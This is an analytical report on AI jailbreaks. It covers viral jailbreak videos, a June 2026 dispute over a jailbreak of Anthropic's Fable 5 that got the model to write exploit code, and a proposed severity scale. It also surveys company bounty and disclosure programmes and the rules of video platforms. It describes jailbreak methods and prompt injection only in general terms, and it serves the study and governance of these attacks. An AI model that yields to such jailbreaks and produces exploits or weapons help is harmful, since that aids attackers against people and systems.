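Total use of the prompt has risen fiftyfold, but that figure greatly overstates the video's effect on harmful use. Harmful uses of the prompt have risen by 110 a day, while harmful uses of other jailbreaks have fallen by 50, presumably because some people switched, so the net increase is 60. If harmful use also rose by 5% on a similar model that the video didn't affect, then about 27 of those 60 would have happened anyway, and the video caused roughly 33. Those 33 uses might still mean 33 more victims a day.

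AI companies have most of the records needed for such a count. They can search for the prompt and reworded versions of it, and see when each use happened. Deciding which uses were harmful is harder, because a curious teenager, a safety researcher and a would-be bomber may all type the same first question. What they do next is more revealing, since someone who is only curious will usually stop after one answer, while someone with a plan may come back for days and ask about practical problems. For sexual images, even a single use is strong evidence of harm if the user uploaded a photograph of a real person.

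Companies would also need a fair comparison. They could compare use of a jailbreak before and after a video of it suddenly becomes popular, especially if the video spreads in one country before another. They could also compare use before and after a platform removes something. When Reddit banned its main jailbreaking forum in December 2025, AI companies could have checked whether use of the forum's prompts fell, and whether harmful uses fell along with harmless ones. Comparing jailbreaks that appear in videos with those that don't would be misleading, because presenters choose the ones that work best.

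With results like these, the earlier timing calculation could use a measured rise in place of the invented twentyfold one. Companies have reason not to publish them, because the figures would also reveal how often people misuse their models. They could let an outside researcher analyze the records and publish only the totals.

Nobody has such records for open-weight models running on private computers. Researchers would have to look for the damage itself, for example by checking whether schools and helplines receive more reports of fake sexual images in the weeks after a popular video. They would miss victims who never find out or never complain, and they would still struggle to tell which model somebody had used.

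## How dangerous is a given jailbreak? The Fable 5 dispute

Companies and governments often have to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is before anyone has misused it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic had set its classifiers strictly enough that they blocked many harmless cybersecurity requests, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. When a classifier blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

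Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, possibly because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and that the rest contained only general information already public. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a technique that works on nearly every chatbot, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst requests. Outsiders couldn't easily check either account, since a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer.

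Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, had meanwhile found a different technique that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told the government about it privately. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

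The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The NSA said it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday officials urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but didn't agree, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

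The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

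According to *Fable's return and fallout*, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in the talks. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### What each side said

The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons therefore comes from individual officials and advisers.

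David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Sacks denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

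Officials were also worried about Chinese access to the models, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. That would help explain why the order was about foreigners, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well.

Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know, and had said at the launch that no model was likely to be immune to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours. But Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

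In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

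Anthropic's point about a general rule is hard to dispute. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If any jailbreak were reason enough to take a model offline, no company could keep a model on the market. The government therefore needed to show that this jailbreak was unusually dangerous.

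### How bad was it?

Anthropic tested whether attackers could get the same help from other models. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also write the code to exploit the one flaw. An attacker would have gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get these results.

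Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask and that the government had badly overreacted to the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). More than a hundred security experts called for the government to reverse its decision, according to Techzine. Moussouris didn't consider the technique a jailbreak, but Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

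Anthropic has strong evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what else they might have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos special. The NSA seems to have thought the guardrails could be removed entirely, which would be far more serious, but it hasn't published its tests.

Anthropic also described the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits, and the model wrote one. A safeguard therefore failed, though this gave attackers nothing new.

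Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. If weaker models can do the same work, the change probably added very little security while inconveniencing programmers doing harmless work. Government pressure, like a viral video, can evidently lead a company to make a fix aimed at the particular jailbreak that caused the trouble.

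Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did, the shutdown is harder to justify, because the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had found inadequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not concede this. When he withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording allows for the view that the danger had been real until Anthropic fixed it.

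### The private report had more effect than the public posts

There is no sign that Pliny's dramatic public posts influenced the government, which acted on a report that hardly anyone had read. A private report that reaches somebody with power over a company can put far more pressure on the company than publishing a jailbreak.

Very few researchers can reach a Treasury secretary by phone, though. xAI did not answer Barton-Cooper's email, which described a jailbreak that sounds much worse than anything in the Amazon report. The responses depended more on who reported the jailbreak than on how dangerous it was, which is a good argument for the clearinghouse that he and Gleave propose.

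Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle. Customers lost a product without seeing the evidence against it, and Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the action raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government could have published a description of what the model did and an independent judgment of its severity without releasing the prompt.

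### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a scale for grading jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and by opening a programme for reporting them. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

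- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill somebody who already has the jailbreak needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak. A technique that is already public gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

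The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer may raise the computed level but can't lower it. The scorer might raise it, for example, because a single answer is very dangerous, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak could be combined with other unfixed flaws.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces an example found in common tutorials is CJS-0. In a hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. A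 jailbreak's level can therefore fall if it is rescored later, though nobody may lower the original level.

### What a popular video does to the score

A simplified version of the scale shows the effect of publicity. It assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1 to 4 are CJS-1, 5 to 8 are CJS-2, 9 to 12 are CJS-3 and 13 to 16 are CJS-4. Anthropic's own bands may differ. In the example, a researcher reports a useful jailbreak privately, and a popular video later shows the working prompt. The last column gives the result for a jailbreak with no capability gain.

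| | Useful jailbreak, private | Useful jailbreak, after the video | No capability gain, private or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Level | CJS-2 (medium) | CJS-3 (high) | CJS-0 (informational) |

Only discoverability changes, because ease of weaponization already assumes the attacker has the jailbreak. A video that showed only the result would leave discoverability at or near 0 unless viewers could easily work out the method.

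In this version, the video raises the severity of any useful jailbreak by one level. Since each level is several times more serious than the last, adding points works roughly like multiplying the danger. This makes sense if ten times as many users means ten times as much harm. Multiplication also explains the special rule for zero, because sharing a jailbreak more widely doesn't help attackers if it gives them nothing new.

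That reasoning holds for experienced attackers but is less convincing for a video's audience. Bostrom's attention hazard applies, since a beginner may not know that an easily found method exists. The capability axis also gives its highest score to jailbreaks that do expert-level work or speed up experts, and most viewers aren't experts. The method in the Kia and Hyundai videos probably taught professional car thieves very little. A comparable scale for car theft might have rated it close to zero, and the scoring could have stopped before anyone considered how many teenagers would see the clips.

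Another weakness is that the score depends on what other companies' models will do. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, attackers can get more help from it, so jailbreaks of other companies' models appear less serious. Each company could then truthfully say that jailbreaks of its own models added nothing, even though attackers had more help than before.

Other scales treat publicity differently. CNAS proposes an axis called diffusion, which distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks out of ten without considering publicity. It bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models the jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for and 30% on how dangerous the answers are.

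AI companies could borrow a useful compromise from software security. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS) separates a flaw's lasting qualities from the threat, which changes over time, and uses the worst-case threat level until someone supplies better information. AI companies could grade every jailbreak as if it were already public and report the current danger separately. Otherwise a company could use a confidential report's low score as an excuse to delay the fix, even though the score would rise as soon as the prompt leaked.

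### Who should do the scoring

The rule against lowering a level limits how far a company can play down a jailbreak, but a company that controls the capability score can still end the process by setting it to zero. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's tests suggest a score of 0 or close to it, while administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Using the scale would have shown exactly where they disagreed, but not who was right.

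Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility. It would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that scoring project, so he isn't neutral, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that covers capability gain, scope and ease of use.

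CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and grade it. Both have the expertise, and the NSA can use classified information about what attackers already know. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute and did not share its evidence. An independent scorer could take evidence from both sides and publish the score on each axis and the reasons for it, without the jailbreak prompt.

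Whoever scores a jailbreak, the score shouldn't be the only basis for deciding how to respond. The US government used CVSS scores for years to set deadlines for patching its own systems, then dropped that approach because the scores ignored, among other things, whether attackers were using a flaw. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems by itself than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's scale has no axis for whether attackers are using a jailbreak or for how the model is deployed.

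### Biology and self-harm

The axes apply fairly well to biological weapons. Breadth is especially relevant because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone with a jailbreak that works for only one question will get stuck at the next. But the emphasis on experts would be a serious mistake. A jailbreak that brought a group like Aum Shinrikyo up to the level of an ordinary microbiologist could be one of the most dangerous of all, even though experts would learn nothing from it.

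Adding up the scores could also make a secret biological jailbreak look too mild. In the simplified version, a jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability would total 7, which is only medium. A sensible scorer would use the power to raise the level, but a scale for biology shouldn't depend on the scorer doing so.

Capability gain is the wrong thing to measure for self-harm. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, she gains no new ability, and she could find the same advice elsewhere. The jailbreak would therefore score CJS-0 on the scale and get no further assessment. Sexual images pose a similar problem, because the victim suffers just as much even if another tool could have made the picture.

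*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, by the bug bounty company Intigriti, recommends grading such failures by the type of harm, the people affected and how often the failure could reach them. On such a scale, a jailbreak that gets diet advice on a teenager's account could score highly even though it adds nothing to what is already online. A popular video of the working prompt would raise the score further, because it could reach the teenagers the safeguard was meant to protect.

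## What AI companies let researchers report and publish

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those (27%) accepted reports of them, which is about 1% of the 264 companies.

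A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. But a researcher can't know in advance which companies will act.

Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a technology research firm, and counted each company once. The sample therefore includes the makers of the best-known models and many companies that build products on them, but not businesses that have only added a chatbot to their website. The model makers were much better prepared than the rest. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added programmes since.

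### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table compares their programmes, including two at OpenAI that mostly pay for other kinds of flaw.

| Programme (date of terms) | What it covers | Top reward | Who may take part | NDA and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
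| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information, evasion of account bans; most jailbreaks excluded | No figure in the announcement | Any researcher may apply | No NDA mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2026) | Flaws in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers | OpenAI encourages "responsible" disclosure |
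| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (August 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants | NDA; consent needed to publish, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (August 2026) | Cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | No NDA; publication once both sides agree on timing |

Both biology programmes set a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer five dangerous questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic gives approved participants its own set of harmful questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, but doesn't publish its grading standard.

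The NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal anything else, including the test questions and information about the models. Anthropic may share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation to Participant", so it could announce a finding that the participant who made it can't mention without permission.

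These agreements can also stop a researcher from warning a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell a rival company that their jailbreak also works on its model. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allows this.

OpenAI pays more for the worst software flaws than for any jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that typical rewards for medium to critical flaws had more than quadrupled. Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now normally earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $100,000. So a universal biology jailbreak can earn more than most critical software flaws, but less than a third of the maximum. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. Of 13 companies that priced AI flaws separately, nine paid more for them than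 for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, but none paid more than its top reward for an ordinary flaw.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety programme, mainly for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It covers, for example, attacks in which planted text makes someone's agent leak private data. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, but will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language, or information that is easy to find with a search engine, don't qualify. A jailbreak that gets dangerous diet advice on a teenager's account might qualify.

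### Anthropic's rules for everyone else

Someone who jailbreaks Claude to get something unrelated to biology or cyberattacks can report it to Anthropic only by email. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public security bounty exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them. The company's responsible disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address.

Both documents promise researchers a reply within three working days and a safe harbour from legal action. Neither promise is likely to cover jailbreaks. The safe harbour protects research that follows the policy, and the 2025 version excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks, but a cautious researcher would also want it to promise not to sue over them.

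Anthropic is also stricter with people who find flaws in its systems than with other software makers. When its models find a flaw in somebody else's software, Anthropic aims to publish the details after 30 or 45 days. That policy doesn't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. These outsiders must keep even the existence of a flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it, and Anthropic has no deadline for doing so.

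An outsider who tried to set such a date might lose the safe harbour, because reports must be "unconditional" and researchers may not threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, so it might well accept a reasonable deadline, but it alone decides what is reasonable. It would be fairer for Anthropic to accept the same deadlines it sets for others.

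### Other developers

Other leading developers offer much less to people who find jailbreaks. The clearest statement from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is its March 2025 reply to a report, printed in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

| Company (date of evidence) | Treatment of jailbreaks and similar flaws | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
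| Google (August 2026) | Jailbreaks excluded | Feedback buttons in its products |
| Meta (August 2026) | Jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (August 2026) | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty | An email address |
| Microsoft (August 2025) | Rewards for some AI flaws | A separate severity table for AI flaws |
| Amazon (August 2025) | AI flaws handled under its ordinary programme | Some bad answers treated as a matter of "responsible AI usage" |
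| DeepSeek (March 2025) | Reported jailbreak not considered a flaw in the system's design | A promise to keep improving its protections |

Piao and colleagues list Microsoft as one of nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reports, and it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company. A company can be in this group without accepting every jailbreak. Google and Meta, for example, are included because they give researchers detailed guidance on other AI flaws.

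DeepSeek thanked the CERT Coordination Center for its report but called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack". The page that carries this reply lists DeepSeek both among the services on which the jailbreak works and as "Not Affected". A company that doesn't count jailbreaks as flaws can be listed as unaffected even when its chatbot can be jailbroken.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got C+, Meta D+ and SpaceXAI D-. The grades cover more than jailbreak reports, so Google DeepMind's C+ doesn't mean its reporting channels are as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that run jailbreak bounties.

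### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", according to Piao and colleagues. Security teams normally ask whether an attacker can reach somebody else's account or data, and tricking a chatbot into swearing doesn't do that. Amazon similarly sees "no clear application security impact" in some false answers. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. This fits the same reasoning, because prompt injection lets an outsider attack a customer.

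This reasoning supports protecting customers but leaves out the people they harm, such as the victims of fake sexual images. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting abusive text. But a spell-checker adds very little to the abuse, whereas a jailbroken model may make the whole image.

Few company policies cover these harms, though the public seems to care about them. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues took from a public database, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably exaggerates the share of these problems, but they are still the kinds of failure that the public hears about most.

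Google and OpenAI also argue that these problems are too hard to fix. Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", while OpenAI has said that problems with a model's security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues reply that this means the companies are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. But ordinary software has never been completely secure either, and companies still pay people to find its flaws.

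The best evidence against OpenAI's argument is that the company pays up to $50,000 for a biology jailbreak. It evidently finds the reports useful, even though its models will remain vulnerable to other jailbreaks.

Meta also says it excludes some AI flaws because nobody can consistently reproduce them. A chatbot may refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth. A company can deal with this by requiring a minimum success rate. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least half the time. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the minimum should probably be much lower, because an attacker can keep trying.

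A better reason for caution is that offering money for any jailbreak would probably bring in thousands of reports of minor ones, such as those that produce rude poems. British officials have warned that sorting such reports takes a lot of effort. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by paying only for universal biology jailbreaks. But neither has a programme aimed at jailbreaks for sexual images or self-harm, which are among the harms that a popular video could spread most easily.

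### Reports that nobody answered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapons jailbreak to xAI, using the address that the company's bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He got only an automated reply.

Companies' poor response to reported flaws predates today's chatbots. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and co-authors found a way to make several companies' language systems misread text and reported it to the companies, but received little response. Most of the companies didn't introduce a fix at the time. The report concerned a technical weakness rather than embarrassing answers, so companies' dislike of content complaints can't fully explain why they responded so little.

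An experienced intermediary can also struggle to get public statements from AI companies. The CERT Coordination Center told seven companies about two jailbreaks in March and April 2025, then published a general description without the prompts on 25 April. Most of the companies had seven weeks to reply before publication, but X had only 17 days. The notice includes a statement from DeepSeek but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

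A company can fix a jailbreak without answering the person who reported it. The notice says that various unnamed companies had changed their services. Without a reply, the researcher doesn't know whether to wait, send more evidence or publish.

A company that responds to a jailbreak report may still be wrong that it has fixed the problem. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he tried one of them again with the same prompts and says it still worked. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his new reports. The article, in Greek, relays his complaint without a response from the company, so it is weak evidence of what happened. A third party could easily test the claim, which is a good reason for companies to let researchers share old prompts with outside testers.

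Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies leave some reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI worries about being sued, but not that it or any other company ignores reports for that reason.

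### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts the promise agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it, and support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim.

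The exemption from terms of service matters most for jailbreaks, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's rules. But the promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, the shop can't promise anything on OpenAI's behalf. The promise protects testing and cooperation with the company, but doesn't give researchers a general right to publish.

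It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. Help Net Security named none in its report on the launch. The AI safe harbour field was empty in HackerOne's May 2026 records for Anthropic's bounty, and also in those for Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which is now closed. The older programme did have HackerOne's general safe harbour for security research. Anthropic may just prefer its own wording, but that wording seems to leave out jailbreaks, so adopting HackerOne's version would be a real improvement.

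### What the rules mean for someone planning a video

Anyone who hopes to make a video about a biology jailbreak should decide whether to make it before joining either company's programme. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant could tell viewers little more than that they had joined. They would need consent even to show only the result of a jailbreak that Anthropic had already fixed. If OpenAI's current NDA is as broad as the one for GPT-5.5, a participant also couldn't show the company's emails, even to support a complaint that it had rejected their work unfairly.

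The main drawback of these terms is that the public may never learn that the safeguard failed. Before submitting anything, a researcher who wants to disclose the failure could ask the company for written permission to publish a general description of it, though the company may refuse.

Anthropic's cyber programme suits a video maker much better, though it pays nothing. It sets no maximum wait before publication, so the video maker should propose a date in the first message.

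Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no bounty programme for jailbreaks of their models, so researchers have no NDA to sign. This leaves the companies without their best means of persuading researchers to delay publication, since a video maker loses no bounty by publishing at once. Someone who reports privately may also never get an answer. Even so, video makers should report a dangerous jailbreak to the company first and leave the prompt out of the video.

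A few demonstrations need hardly any caution. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt and publishes the prompts itself, so a video of this would reveal very little. A clip of a chatbot swearing also needs hardly any caution, since OpenAI won't pay for such a report and has no urgent need to receive it privately.

People who never join a programme are still subject to the terms they accepted when they opened an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and that safe harbours may not apply. A company could close the account, which would be a serious problem for someone whose channel depends on testing its chatbot. But under the companies' own rules, that may be the worst penalty for posting a complete working prompt. By contrast, a researcher who signed an NDA and reported the same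 jailbreak privately can't tell the public that it exists.

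## What video platforms and the law allow

A video maker who hasn't signed an NDA still has to follow the platform's rules and the law. In the United States, the right to free speech restricts only the government, so YouTube can remove a lawful video, and a video it leaves up might still break the law.

### What the platforms forbid

YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* doesn't mention AI jailbreaks. The nearest rule bans hacking demonstrations made with "intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm to others". Most people who film jailbreaks want attention or better safeguards, so this rule will rarely apply. YouTube hosts jailbreak tutorials, including one with about 760,000 views, which suggests that the company doesn't treat them as banned hacking, though it may not have noticed them.

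YouTube also bans instructions for killing or severely injuring people, including bomb-making instructions, presumably whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A presenter who hides the prompt but shows a model's full answer about bomb-making would break the rules. One who shows the prompt and blurs the answer might not break any specific rule, even though viewers could use the prompt to get the answer themselves. YouTube warns that its list is incomplete, so it could remove the second video too, but its rules cover dangerous answers more clearly than dangerous prompts.

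The policy also covers links and spoken instructions to visit another site, so a presenter can't avoid a ban by leaving forbidden material out of the video and sending viewers to a Discord server to get it.

YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content, and for content in the public interest. For example, it may allow a documentary that shows people taking drugs if the film discourages drug use and doesn't explain how to make or buy them. A jailbreak video that shows only the result closely resembles that documentary. But YouTube warns that a news report on a dangerous game may be acceptable while clips taken from it out of context may not be. The exception that protects a careful jailbreak video might therefore not cover a ten-second clip that somebody reposts from it.

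YouTube usually gives only a warning for a first violation, and the warning expires after 90 days if the creator takes a training course and doesn't break the same rule again. YouTube may close a channel after three strikes within 90 days, after one severe case, or if the whole channel is devoted to breaking a rule, which is a risk for anyone who posts only jailbreak tutorials.

TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which were due for replacement on 24 September, banned "promotion of crime, or instructions on how to commit harmful acts", whatever the presenter's intent. TikTok has also made limited exceptions for educational and documentary content. Under a system introduced in 2023, strikes expire after 90 days, but users can lose their account for a single serious violation. TikTok can also leave a video up while keeping it out of the For You feed. This seems a good way to treat a borderline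 jailbreak video, because people can still find it by searching, but TikTok won't recommend it to a mass audience.

The best-known removal of jailbreak material in 2025 and 2026 was Reddit's ban of the whole r/ChatGPTJailbreak forum. Reddit's site-wide rules forbid illegal content and interference with the site, but they are short and leave the company a lot of discretion.

### When a broad rule catches teachers

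On 2 July 2019, YouTube added "instructional hacking and phishing" to its examples of banned content. According to 9to5Google's *YouTube no longer allows ‘instructional hacking and phishing’ videos* (2019), this meant teaching viewers to get around the protections of secure computers or to steal passwords and personal data. Nearly every computer security course teaches students how to get around such protections.

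YouTube gave a strike to Null Byte, a channel for "aspiring ethical hackers", over a video about launching fireworks by Wi-Fi, then withdrew the strike the next day (Firstpost, 2019). YouTube already had an exception for educational videos, so it made a mistake in applying its rules as well as in writing them. The current rule is based on intent, which protects teachers better but requires moderators to guess why somebody made a video.

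TikTok had similar trouble in 2021. Vice's *TikTok Is Removing Educational Hacking Videos* quoted a creator who found that naming a particular device was enough to get a video removed, so he called it something else. A filter for the word "jailbreak" would probably work just as badly, flagging news reports and missing tutorials that use another word.

### When instructions are protected speech

American law strongly protects speech about illegal acts. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and ruled that the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A presenter who explains a jailbreak to a general audience will rarely meet that test.

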